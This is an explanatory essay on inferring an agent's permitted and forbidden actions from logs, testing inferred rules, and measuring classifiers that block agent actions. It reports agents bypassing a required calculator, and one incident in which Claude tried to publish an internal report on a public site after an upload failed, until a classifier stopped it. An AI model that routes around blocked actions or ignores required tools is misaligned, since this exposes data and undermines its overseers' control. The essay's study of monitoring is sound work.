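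Even a careful approval is ambiguous. A developer who lets an agent delete a folder may think that deleting folders is harmless, or may know that this particular folder has a backup. In the second case, it would be wrong to infer a rule that allows all deletions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, measured this difference by asking 203 people in the United States what data an imaginary future assistant could share. Participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". When they correctly judged that a task needed the data, 42% of their answers were "always" and 47% were "yes, but ask me next time". A log that labelled both answers "approved" would lose the distinction, although more than half of these approvals were for one occasion only.

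People also approve things because the request makes them seem necessary. When participants mistakenly thought a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that many people believe the agent even when it is wrong.

Denials are also ambiguous. A developer can reject a command because the company forbids it, because it targets the wrong file or because there is a faster way. Only the first reason indicates a constraint. Most of the 39% of plans that users rejected were probably poor rather than forbidden. A learner that can't distinguish these reasons will mistake criticism of an agent's work for prohibitions.

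The log also depends on which permission prompts people saw. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, after which the log contains no individual decisions on those actions. Since August 2026, the classifier has made most of these decisions by default for many Claude Code users. A company that learns rules from its denials will mostly reproduce Anthropic's classifier, including its mistakes, and may learn little about the company's own policies.

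### Predicting what people will allow

If people's choices are predictable, an agent could ask them fewer questions and save their attention for the difficult ones. Wu and colleagues built a predictor that combines a person's earlier answers with those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it answered only with high confidence. Without any of the person's earlier answers, its accuracy was 66.9%, and answers from one to four earlier tasks raised that by 10.8 percentage points.

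They attribute this to people often giving the same answer throughout an area of life. For entertainment and smart-home tasks, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the same data, emphasises how much answers vary between people and between situations, and finds few requests that everyone would allow or everyone would refuse. The two interpretations are compatible, but answers are easiest to predict for entertainment and smart-home tasks, where mistakes matter least.

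In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) found lower agreement between a model's decisions and people's own. They collected 14,682 decisions about smartphone permissions from 307 people, each of whom also wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences. GPT-4o matched 66.5% of individual decisions without the statement and 70.4% with it. Always refusing would have matched about 56%. Agreement with the personalised model varied widely, from 22% for one participant to 100% for another. Some people wrote permissive statements but refused most requests, or the reverse.

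Adding eight of a person's earlier decisions to the prompt lowered overall agreement by about one percentage point. The model became more cautious, allowing less of what the person had refused but also refusing more of what the person had allowed.

Some of the disagreement came from choices that people later changed their minds about. In 611 cases where a participant and the model had disagreed about whether to allow access, Groschupp and colleagues showed the participant the model's decision and reasoning. Participants then preferred the model's decision 49% of the time. They accepted refusals of things they had allowed (60%) more often than permission for things they had refused (27%). Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can persuade people without being right. Still, if about half of the disputed labels change after a short explanation, a learner that reproduces the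 original labels perfectly has learned some mistakes.

Personal preferences also differ from a company's rules. If one customer shares their location and another refuses, both labels can be correct, and the learner should model each customer's preferences separately. When two supervisors give opposite verdicts on the same type of refund, either at least one has misread the policy or the event record lacks the fact that distinguishes the cases. The engineer should ask the supervisors which explanation is right before letting an algorithm resolve the disagreement by majority vote.

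Better prompts can remove some of the ambiguity. They can let reviewers specify whether an approval covers this action, this task or all similar actions, and whether a denial means "not allowed" or "not what I wanted". The company can also copy Anthropic's test and occasionally display a dangerous command that will never run. If a reviewer rejects 18 of 20 such commands, the engineer has a rough estimate of $d$ for that person. To estimate $f$, the engineer can have a second reviewer check a sample of the person's denials for mistakes. The engineer can then give more weight to labels from attentive reviewers, and approvals from a reviewer who rejects 1 test command in 20 should count for almost nothing.

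## Writing inferred constraints in natural language

Rule learners and likelihood methods can only find rules that can be expressed with the fields and predicates someone chose beforehand. A language model can read the transcripts and write the rule as a sentence, such as "Don't send a refund to a card other than the one that paid for the order", without anyone first defining a "same card" field. A supervisor with no training in logic can read the sentence and correct it if it is wrong.

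The drawback is that the sentence is not based on a likelihood. A language model writes whatever its training makes probable after those transcripts, and that training included a lot of text about refunds, so the sentence may reflect that text rather than the transcripts.

### From service chats to a workflow

Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Conversations into Workflows*, used language models to write step-by-step procedures from customer-service chats. A workflow in their sense is a list of steps with conditions. If a billing error is real, for example, the operator offers a refund, and otherwise asks for the customer's membership level. Their system produces one as follows:

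1. GPT-4o mini reduces each chat to its procedural elements, which are what the customer wanted, the details that came up (such as the order number) and the steps the operator took.
2. An embedding model turns these elements into lists of numbers, so that chats with similar procedures lie close together. For each type of request, the system keeps the chats nearest to the average, usually 75 of them.
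3. A language model writes an imaginary exchange between a "Guide", who asks about conditions and decision points, and an "Implementer", who answers from the chats. One question is what to do when a return is too late for the customer's membership level.
4. The model reads the chats together with these questions and answers, and writes the workflow.

Choubey and colleagues test an inferred workflow by splitting the true workflow into all its possible paths and simulating a chat for each one. One bot plays the customer, and another plays an operator who follows the inferred workflow. A path counts as correct if the chat ends as the true workflow requires. They turned to simulation after human annotators agreed only moderately when comparing workflows step by step.

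They used two sets of chats based on the same workflows. In one, people played the operators and sometimes skipped, merged or reordered steps. In the other, a language model generated chats that followed the workflows exactly. With GPT-4o, the questions and answers raised the share of correct paths, averaged over request types, from 47% to 59% on the human chats and from 69% to 87% on the synthetic ones. Across four models and both sets, the average gain was 12 percentage points. The best result on the human chats was 61%, from o3-mini, while a bot with the true workflow reached 97%. Models can therefore recover most of a procedure from records that follow it exactly, but much less from the records people leave.

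### What typical chats leave out

Keeping the typical chats gave the best results for three of the four models. Selecting chats for variety consistently made the workflows worse, because it brought in outliers and operators' mistakes. Choubey and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may reduce diversity.

That is a reasonable trade for learning a procedure but a bad one for learning prohibitions, which appear in the unusual chats where a customer asks for something the operator won't do. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refund chats contain a refusal to send the refund to a different card. A random sample of 75 chats has a 21% chance of missing all 20. The 75 chats nearest the average will probably include none of them, because a refusal moves a chat away from the average.

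An engineer who wants to find prohibitions should run a separate search over the whole log for refusals, requests for approval, abandoned attempts and tasks completed in an unusually roundabout way. For each hit, the engineer can retrieve the most similar chat in which the operator went ahead. The difference between the two chats is a good candidate for the rule's condition. Choubey and colleagues did not test this kind of search.

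A workflow also leaves prohibitions implicit unless the procedure includes a refusal, such as turning down a late return without a receipt. If a path ends with a refund to the original card, the reader can't tell whether other cards are forbidden or never came up. An agent that treats the workflow as a complete list of permitted actions will produce the same false blocks as AgentGuardian's graph, and one that treats it as guidance will find nothing forbidden. The simulation can't expose this gap because the customer bot has no instruction to press for something the firm forbids. It only answers the operator's questions or looks for an alternative when it lacks a detail.

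### Principles from pairs of choices

A record of two options, one chosen and one rejected, is closer to a prohibition because it includes what somebody turned down. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, infer written principles from such pairs. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem starts from the feedback and looks for the list:

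$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n .$$

Here $p_o$ are the original choices, $p_M(c)$ are the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it reads the constitution $c$, and $n$ is the largest number of principles allowed. The data are pairs of chatbot answers with a note of which one a person or a model preferred. The algorithm has five steps:

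1. **Generate.** A language model sees one pair and the choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. **Cluster.** An embedding model groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. **Subsample.** The algorithm keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. **Test.** For every pair, a model reports which answer each principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant.
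5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops principles that don't help to reconstruct the choices and, by default, those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$.

An engineer could adapt this to agents by pairing each action that a supervisor stopped with the action that replaced it. The filter would need to change, because it is biased against prohibitions. Suppose a ban on paying other cards is relevant to 10 pairs in a log of 1,000 and right every time, so that it scores +10. The 10% threshold removes it. Even with a lower threshold, it would rank far below a weak stylistic preference that is relevant to 600 pairs and right in 55% of them, which scores 330 − 270 = +60. A prohibition needs a score that counts only the cases where it applies and gives more weight to the harmful ones.

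### The same list under different readers

Even a good list of principles doesn't determine what an agent will do. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) describe three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator decides which option each principle favours in a given case, and an executor combines those judgements into a decision. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that reads the whole list and settles conflicts between principles in ways nobody wrote down. A majority vote over the principles is a transparent alternative.

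Clifford and colleagues held the principles fixed and compared executors on three public datasets with six models. The language-model executor and the majority vote made the same choice only 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They then improved the principles by discarding weak candidates early and rewriting middling ones using cases where they had failed. Agreement rose to 78%. The majority vote's accuracy on new pairs rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, while the language model's rose from 64.5% to 65.5%. They suggest that part of the language model's original advantage came from using criteria that were not in the list.

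The votes also depend on which model casts them. When two different models agreed that a principle applied, they picked the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated runs of one model.

Suppose a support agent works from three inferred principles: settle complaints in one contact, offer the fastest remedy, and don't refund to a different card. A customer demands a refund to a new card. The first two principles favour the refund and the third forbids it, so a majority vote would approve it, and a language model weighing the three might do the same. To prevent this, the list has to state that a prohibition overrides any number of other principles. Exceptions should be written into the prohibition itself, since a separate rule permitting some refunds would conflict with it.

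A veto settles how rules combine, but two models can still disagree about whether a rule applies. The 73% figure doesn't estimate how often they would disagree about refunds, because preferences between chatbot answers are much vaguer than refund rules. The engineer can measure the disagreement by having two models apply the list to the same logged events, then reading the cases where they differ. The company should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model that applies the rules. Where suitable fields exist, the rule can be translated into predicates like those in AutoSpec or VEPA, so that no model has to interpret it.

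### Written rules from expert auditors

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested written rules on real work at a large Chinese logistics carrier. Auditors there review liability for damaged parcels, approve or reject each case and assign it to a category. Software recorded the clicks, typing and screens of two experts over 555 cases. A vision-language model turned 476 of these recordings into structured records, from which a language model wrote a first set of rules.

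A refinement loop then applied the rules to cases with known decisions and grouped the errors by cause: a missing rule, a wrong rule, or two rules in conflict. It patched one cause at a time and checked that the patch did not break decisions that had been right before. (*PolicyBank* (2026) uses feedback in a similar way to refine an agent's reading of a policy that already exists.)

On 111 cases, five models averaged 69.2% correct decisions with the first draft and 70.3% with no rules at all. Eight rounds of refinement raised the average to 78.9%, but on the same cases that had guided the refinement. Results on 139 fresh cases were less favourable:

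| Model and task | No rules | First draft | Refined by people | Refined by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, approve or reject | 82.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% | 80.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, approve or reject | 84.2% | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, category | 36.7% | 36.7% | 48.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, category | 37.4% | 35.3% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

The refined rules helped both models choose the category, but both made their best decisions with no rules. Zha and colleagues use the term "authority displacement" for a strong model following an explicit rule even where its own judgement would have been better. A weaker model, Kimi, gained 22.8 percentage points from the first draft of the rules. Inferred rules that read well can still make a capable agent worse, so a company should always compare them with using no rules.

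Refinement did find conventions that general knowledge would not supply. A "C:" at the start of a reviewer's comment marked an approval. One screen displayed the current liability code instead of the original one, which led to faulty rules and lowered accuracy in one round from 90% to 70%. The model had missed both conventions when it first read the records, and only the errors they caused revealed them.

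For production, the team wrote the rules as Python code and extended them over 22 days. On 993 cases, this version was 79.6% accurate, compared with 69.8% for Opus 4.6 with the refined rules in its prompt. The gap partly reflects the extra engineering, as Zha and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, most cases end in approval, so approving everything would have scored 76.6% on a held-out set of 1,462 cases, where the code scored 77.3%. The code's F1 for rejections, the decisions most like prohibitions, was only 0.38. The auditors whose decisions were used as the correct answers could also see the system's recommendation before deciding, which may have biased them towards it.

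### Evidence or expectation

The main objection to this approach is that the model may write a rule from its built-in knowledge instead of the one in the logs. Choubey and colleagues found a clear case in shipping problems. Under the true workflow, operators were supposed to ask the customer for the shipping status, but models often wrote that the operator should look it up in the system. The same error appeared with the synthetic chats, which followed the true workflow exactly, so Choubey and colleagues attribute it to the models' built-in knowledge. Two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, made this error for five types of request.

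Expected rules can still be useful if the engineer knows that they are expected. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates them on purpose to test agents. In its opening example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's card. Neither the agent's system prompt nor its tool definitions include the rule that only the owner may change a reservation. A log of honest customers' requests would offer hardly any chance to learn this rule.

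AgenTest takes candidate rules from the prompt, the tool definitions and a language model's knowledge of the business. It drops a candidate based on business knowledge if it relies on something the agent's environment doesn't define, such as passengers being "eligible to travel". It then splits each rule into cases that state the conditions, the request and the required behaviour. For airline, retail and telecom agents, this produced 551 specific rules. Human reviewers judged that all of the rules from tool definitions were correct, as were 91.2% of those from prompts and 80.6% of those from business knowledge.

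In tests with two underlying models, agents broke 89 and 121 of these rules, of which 45 and 44, respectively, appeared in neither the prompt nor the tool definitions. Domain knowledge is therefore a productive source of candidate rules, especially for rare, harmful actions that seldom appear in logs. But about one in five of the rules it supplied was wrong, and the wrong ones sound sensible enough that a supervisor skimming the list might well approve them. One prohibited deliveries to post-office boxes, with no basis in the sources, and another forbade duplicate items in an exchange although the tool explicitly allowed them.

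### A check with altered logs

The way to find out how much the logs contributed is to change them and see whether the rule changes too. For the refund desk, the check could go as follows:

1. Give the model the tool descriptions without any transcripts and ask for the firm's prohibitions. Whatever it writes here owes nothing to the log.
2. Plant an arbitrary rule. Edit the transcripts so that operators use the override freely, except on orders whose number ends in 7, and leave plenty of those orders in the log.
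3. Reverse a conventional rule. Edit the transcripts so that operators check the customer's identity for refunds under €50 but never for larger ones.
4. Run the rule-writing procedure 20 times on the original log and on each altered one. Score each rule by the decisions it gives on new events, since two rules can read alike and decide differently.

If the model writes a rule with probability $a$ when the log contains the pattern and $b$ when it doesn't, seeing the rule multiplies the odds that the log contains the pattern by $a/b$. Suppose the model writes "check identity before every refund" in 19 of 20 runs on the original log and in 16 of 20 on the reversed log. The factor is about 1.2, which would raise a probability of 10% to only 12%. The rule may well describe the log correctly, but seeing the model write it is almost no evidence that it does. Even a large factor would only be evidence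 that the log contains the pattern, and wouldn't show that breaking the pattern is prohibited.

Findeis and colleagues ran an early version of this check on preferences between texts. One small dataset followed arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. Another reversed conventional preferences, so that the false, useless or impolite answer was always preferred. In both, a model with the inferred principles matched the original choices better than one without them. On a larger set of human preferences with every choice reversed, GPT-4o matched 66% of the choices with its inferred principles and 27% without. Given the same principles, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance, so a model may fail to follow an unconventional rule that another model wrote down correctly.

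Each of those pairs shows the rejected option next to the chosen one, which makes the pattern easy to see. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They invented 48 arbitrary norms for a group of debating agents, such as including a dagger symbol in every message or writing "drendal" for "and". A newcomer who broke the norm got no useful reply from the others. In one setup, a model read transcripts of the group, wrote down the norm and then edited the newcomer's messages to fit. The edited messages followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. When a model edited the messages directly from the examples, without first writing a rule, they followed the norm 61% of the time on average.

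In their written rules, the models also often listed individual agents' harmless quirks as requirements, although nobody enforced them. One description listed two symbols and two odd words as required, when the group enforced only one of the symbols. Showing the models messages that had received no response reduced this error but didn't eliminate it. The error also persisted when a quirk took up much of the available space, such as opening with a sonnet when messages could not exceed 200 words. In a support log, a model making the same error would report one operator's favourite greeting as company policy.

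*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 50 arbitrary norms in simulated places such as a café or a clothing shop. The tested model enters as a newcomer and spends 200 steps pursuing its own task among other agents, while a red cross marks anyone who breaks the norm. The model keeps a written statement of its best guess at the norm. In later trials, where it could no longer revise that statement, Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation 55% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44%. When the experimenters gave GPT-5.6 Sol the true norm, its rate rose to 91%, so its main difficulty was inferring the norm.

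The models' statements improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after acceptable behaviour. This is a problem for permitted-only logs, which contain only acceptable behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept stating that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another group, while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. Scobee and Sastry's method would have dropped that rule after the first such move. A program can make the same check on any written rule that it can translate into a test on events, by searching the log for accepted cases that break the rule and sending them back to the model.

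Li and colleagues also found less confusion between norms and habits. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly, they gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its performance stayed perfect on six of the eight. Stronger models may therefore be better at distinguishing norms from habits, at least when violations are visibly marked. None of these experiments used records of real tool-using work, where such marks are rare.

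### From three transcripts to a rule

Consider three shortened transcripts from a support desk.

- **Transcript A.** A customer wants €60 back for a lamp but has closed the card that paid for it, and asks for the money on a new card. The refund form has a field for another account. The operator leaves it empty, explains that refunds can only go to the original card, and issues store credit.
- **Transcript B.** A customer asks for a €240 refund on a partner's card. The operator passes the request to the payments team, which denies it with the note "third party". The operator refunds the original card.
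- **Transcript C.** The bank rejects a €35 refund to the original card. The operator forwards the rejection notice, the payments team approves the customer's own bank account, and the operator pays the refund there.

A language model might write this candidate rule: "Don't send a refund to any account other than the one that paid for the order, unless the bank has rejected a refund to that account and the payments team has approved another account in the customer's name." The engineer should ask for the evidence behind each part.

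| Part of the rule | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No refunds to other accounts | In A, the operator states the limit and takes another route. In B, the payments team denies a request. | The operator in A may be mistaken, and the denial in B may concern only third parties. |
| Scope: refunds, but not store credit | In A, the operator issues store credit without asking anyone. | One case can't show whether store credit has limits of its own. |
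| Exception needs approval | In C, payment follows approval. In B, the team uses its power to deny. | Approval alone might be enough. |
| Exception needs a bank rejection | C includes a rejection notice. | The closed card in A might have led to one too, but nobody tried. |
| Exception needs the customer's own account | The approved account in C is the customer's, and the denied one in B is not. | B and C also differ in amount and in the bank's rejection. |
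| No limit on the amount | None. | The only approved case is also the smallest, so the firm may make exceptions only below €50. |

The model might also add a sensible condition that appears in no transcript, such as "after checking the customer's identity". To catch such additions, the engineer can require a quotation for every clause and have a program confirm that the quotation occurs in the transcripts, as AgenTest does with the prompts it reads. A clause without a quotation goes on a separate list of expected rules for a supervisor to confirm or reject.

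The exception requires three conditions together, so the ban should apply whenever any one is missing. None of the three transcripts lacks only one condition. Transcript A lacks both the rejection and the approval, and B lacks all three. The most useful cases to look for in the rest of the log, or to ask the payments team about, are therefore a rejected refund with an approved account in someone else's name, a rejected refund to the customer's own account without approval, and an approved payment to the customer's own account with no prior rejection by the bank. A large refund that meets all three conditions would show whether the amount matters.

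## Testing whether an inferred constraint is correct and transfers

The refund rule inferred from those three transcripts fits all of them, but so do many rules that the firm would reject. Since fit alone can't show which rule is correct, an engineer should first test the inference method on a log where the correct rule is already known.

### Planting a known rule

Robotics researchers can do this easily because they build the simulated world themselves. Qadri and colleagues, for example, placed a round obstacle in a simulated field, trained drivers to avoid it on about 200 different journeys, and compared the region that their method inferred with the true one. The equivalent for tool-using agents takes five steps:

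1. Write the rule as a program that gives a verdict on any event. Include an arbitrary detail that a language model couldn't guess, such as "no refund to a bank account that the customer changed in the last nine days".
2. Run agents on varied tasks with the rule in their instructions. Include tasks where breaking it would save effort.
3. Run the same tasks without the rule. These runs supply the unconstrained rate and a second log that contains no rule.
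4. Delete the instructions and anything else that gives the rule away, then apply the inference method to both logs.
5. Score each inferred rule by its verdicts on new events, including many that break the true rule. Count separately any rules that the method "finds" in the log without one.

Altering a log, as in the earlier check on written rules, shows whether an inferred rule depends on the evidence. Planting a rule also shows whether the inferred rule is correct. The engineer can repeat the test with 200, 50 and 10 opportunities, or with operators who make mistakes 2% of the time, to see when the method fails.

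Agents don't always follow the rules in their instructions. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), Sharma, Barke and Zorn extracted rules from agents' prompts and tool descriptions and checked them against 424 transcripts from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They found violations that checking only the final outcome had missed, such as agents bypassing a calculator they were required to use. The program from step 1 should therefore check every run before it enters the log.

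The checking program can be wrong too. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a study of compliance auditing, describes a program that paired tool calls with their results by ID. Most transcripts in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, reuse IDs, so the program matched some completed actions with unrelated results. The researchers discovered this only when they wrote a second checker from the policy text, independently of the first.

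Comparing the inferred rule with a very crude one also helps. For the study's policy on spending, only 22 of the 221 acceptable runs included a completed charge or refund. A rule that flagged every payment would have cleared the other 199 without distinguishing permitted payments from forbidden ones. A planted test needs plenty of acceptable payments, or the same crude rule will score well on it.

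*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve agents, comes close to a planted-rule test. In its banking task, the builder doesn't receive the bank's specific policies, and the finished agent has to discover them while serving simulated customers. But the main score depends on whether the agent reached the right outcome and told the customer the required facts. The benchmark reports compliance with identity verification separately, for information only, so a good main score doesn't establish that the agent recovered the rule.

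When a rule is planted in simulated logs, a method's failure to recover it is stronger evidence than its success. A method that fails on clean, simulated logs will probably fail on real ones too, but one that succeeds may still fail on real logs because real operators are messier. For instance, Choubey and colleagues' workflows were much less accurate on human chats than on synthetic ones.

### Holding out tasks, tools and operators

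The usual way to test a learned rule is to set aside some of the data at random. In agent logs, setting aside random lines makes the test too easy because lines from the same session share a customer, an operator and a problem. Splitting by session isn't always enough, because separate sessions can share a task. The τ-bench sample in *Write Once, Check Many* has 300 runs of 50 tasks, an average of six per task. With six runs per task, randomly setting aside 30% of the runs would give a test run a 99.8% chance of sharing its task with at least one training run. The researchers kept all runs of a task together when they drew the sample, and a split into training and test data should do the same.

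| What to hold out | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| Whole tasks | The rule depends on details of particular jobs |
| Tools | The rule names a call instead of the harm |
| Operators or teams | The rule describes a shared habit |
| The most recent weeks | The rule describes an old policy |

With a small log, the engineer can rotate the groups. If there are five operators, for example, the engineer can infer the rule from four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each operator has been held out once. The number of groups limits what this test can establish. Although a log of 10,000 events from four operators contains a lot of evidence about those four people, it contains very little about whether the rule holds for a fifth.

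A test set also loses its value once somebody uses its errors to improve the rule. Anthropic avoided this when it strengthened the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and kept another hidden. On the hidden set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A company could do the same by having its payments team write test cases that the engineer never sees.

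### Counting missed violations and false blocks

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 5 are violations. A rule that catches 98% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable calls will produce these results on average:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 violations | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 9,995 acceptable calls | 199.9 | 9,795.1 |

The rule blocks about 5 bad calls and 200 good ones, so only 2.4% of its blocks are correct. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but a rule that blocked nothing would reach 99.95%. Instead of accuracy, the engineer should report the miss rate and the false-block rate separately, with the number of cases behind each.

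The rule may still be worth having. If each false block costs €5 of a supervisor's time, the 200 false blocks cost €1,000, so the rule saves money when the average violation does more than about €204 of damage. The false-block rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05% for half of the rule's blocks to be correct.

This problem is hard to see on benchmarks because they contain so many violations. In the three collections that Nguyen and colleagues used to test VEPA, 52% of the examples were unsafe. At that rate, about 98% of the same rule's blocks would be correct.

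Anthropic published separate figures for an earlier version of its classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. At those rates, if 5 in every 10,000 calls were violations, the classifier would stop about 4 violations and 40 acceptable calls. It runs a fast filter, then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone would have blocked about 850 acceptable calls and missed 6.6% of violations. Adding the slower check removed most of the false blocks but let more violations through.

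How much harm a false block does depends on what happens next. Claude Code tells the agent the reason for the block so it can try a safer route, and calls in a human after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A refund agent could offer to send the case to a supervisor instead of ending the conversation.

With only 52 violations, the 17% miss rate is uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A perfect score on a small test is also less reassuring than it looks. If the true miss rate is $m$, the probability of no misses in $n$ independent violations is $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time satisfies

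$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and, for small $m$, $\ln(1-m) \approx -m$. This gives an upper limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence. Catching all of 20 violations shows only that the miss rate is below about 15%, and getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300. These must be 300 independent cases, and 300 rewordings of one forbidden refund don't count. The same formula applies to false blocks. If the rule blocks none of 1,000 acceptable calls, its false-block rate could still be 0.3%, or 30 false blocks per 10,000 calls.

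At 5 violations per 10,000 calls, collecting 300 natural violations would take about 600,000 calls. Engineers therefore have to write or generate most of their test violations, which may differ from real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of the real overstepping actions. The two sets contain different kinds of misconduct, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of using synthetic cases. A company should still report results on synthetic and real violations separately.

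### Separating rival rules

Suppose every refund in a log followed an identity check. The log fits both "no refund without an identity check" and "no refund above €100 without an identity check". Only refunds of €100 or less where operators could have skipped the check can favour the broader rule. If operators would skip the check 5% of the time when no rule required it, 60 such refunds favour the broader rule by a factor of about 22.

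The fastest way to decide between the rules is to ask about a case where they give different answers. Here, that can be any refund of up to €100 without a check: "A caller wants €60 back for a broken lamp and hasn't answered the security questions. Everything else is in order. Are you allowed to pay?" If the answer is yes, the broader rule is wrong. If it is no, the €100 rule is wrong as it stands, although a €50 limit would still fit the answer. Asking about €30 next would narrow the range further.

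A program can find such cases when the rules are written as tests on event fields. The logical check in VEPA already searches for a possible event on which two rules make opposite decisions, which Nguyen and colleagues call a witness. An engineer can use a similar search to generate questions for operators. Some of the cases will be nonsense, such as a refund on an order that nobody paid for, so a person should remove those before operators see the list.

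When there are many rival rules, the best question eliminates about half of them whichever way the operator answers. Six such questions can reduce 64 rivals to one. But if each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all six are right is 53%, so it is worth asking a second person the same questions.

The wording of the question also matters, because an operator asked "Would you pay?" may describe a habit instead of the rule. "Are you allowed to pay?" is therefore a better question. If the operator isn't sure, the question should go to whoever sets the policy. Knowing the reason behind an answer can make several more questions unnecessary. For example, an operator who explains that the payment provider requires a check above €100 has supplied the limit, the scope and someone to contact for confirmation.

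### Transfer from one actor to another

A rule inferred from a log can be right for the people who produced the log but wrong for an agent with different abilities. In Qadri and colleagues' forest example, the learned constraint covers the trees and the states from which the demonstrator's car can't avoid hitting them. Control theorists call this region a backward reachable tube.

The proof that the method recovers the whole tube depends on where the expert never goes. Let $\rho_0(s)$ be how often an unconstrained policy visits state $s$, and $\rho_E(s)$ how often the expert visits it. The best classifier for telling their visits apart scores each state by

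$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)} .$$

If the expert visits a state half as often as the unconstrained policy, the score is about 0.7. If the expert never visits it, the score is infinite, which marks the state as forbidden. The score is infinite among the trees and in the doomed region around them. The proof assumes that the expert's behaviour varies enough to reach all the other states at least occasionally, which real experts don't do. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in their experiment to gaps in their demonstrations.

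In that experiment, two simulated cars avoided the same obstacle, but one had less than half the other's control over speed and turning. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was larger. The constraint inferred from each car's journeys resembled that car's tube. Earlier studies had mostly used agile systems, so the method seemed to recover the obstacle itself.

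Qadri and colleagues argue that a constraint learned from a very agile car should work on a less agile one, because the less agile car's planner can add whatever margin it needs. A constraint learned from the less agile car would make the agile car avoid space that it could use safely. A constraint learned from a moderately agile car would make a less agile one too cautious, because the planner would add a safety margin to a region that already includes one.

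The actions a support agent can take safely can depend on how well it can notice and reverse mistakes. Suppose human operators never edit customer records in bulk because their software has no undo function. A ban on bulk edits inferred from their behaviour may combine a real prohibition, such as "don't destroy customer data", with the limits of that software. An agent with preview and undo functions could make many of those edits safely.

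Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and forbidding only what every learned constraint forbids. They haven't tested this, but it is easy to try with logs. If one team never makes bulk edits and another, with better software, makes them on every account except closed ones, the procedure forbids bulk edits only on closed accounts. The engineer should check that both teams work under the same policy, because the procedure would drop a real rule that applied to only one of them.

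The two cars share the same map, so an obstacle learned from one is at least in the right place for the other. Tool calls have no such shared map. If the inferred rule is "no override refund without approval", and the company later gives the agent a tool for editing invoices, the agent can reduce a paid invoice by €180 and trigger an automatic repayment. The company still pays out the €180 without approval, but the rule doesn't apply because the agent didn't issue an override refund.

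Agents sometimes look for another route when one fails. In an incident Anthropic describes, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and a classifier stopped it. A rule against emailing internal reports to outsiders would not have covered the attempt to publish.

Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action by what it would do, regardless of how the command looks. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. It also checks whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends anything there, because a command that is routine for a private repository can leak information if the repository is public.

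An inferred rule should likewise refer to effects, such as "money goes to a customer without approval". Someone must then list each tool's possible effects, and a new tool should need human approval until it is on the list. To test whether this works, the engineer can rename a tool without changing what it does, which should leave every verdict the same. The engineer can then change what the tool does but keep its name, which should change the verdicts wherever the new effect is forbidden. Another test is to infer the rule without data from one real tool, then count the harmful calls to that tool that the rule misses and the harmless ones that it blocks.

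### What the rule adds to the model's own judgement

Language models already avoid many things nobody told them to avoid. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this ability in 205 simulated scenarios based on iPhone functions. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, and the agent should realise that this doesn't include active projects or files without a backup. The agent passed a scenario only if it met every criterion on a list.

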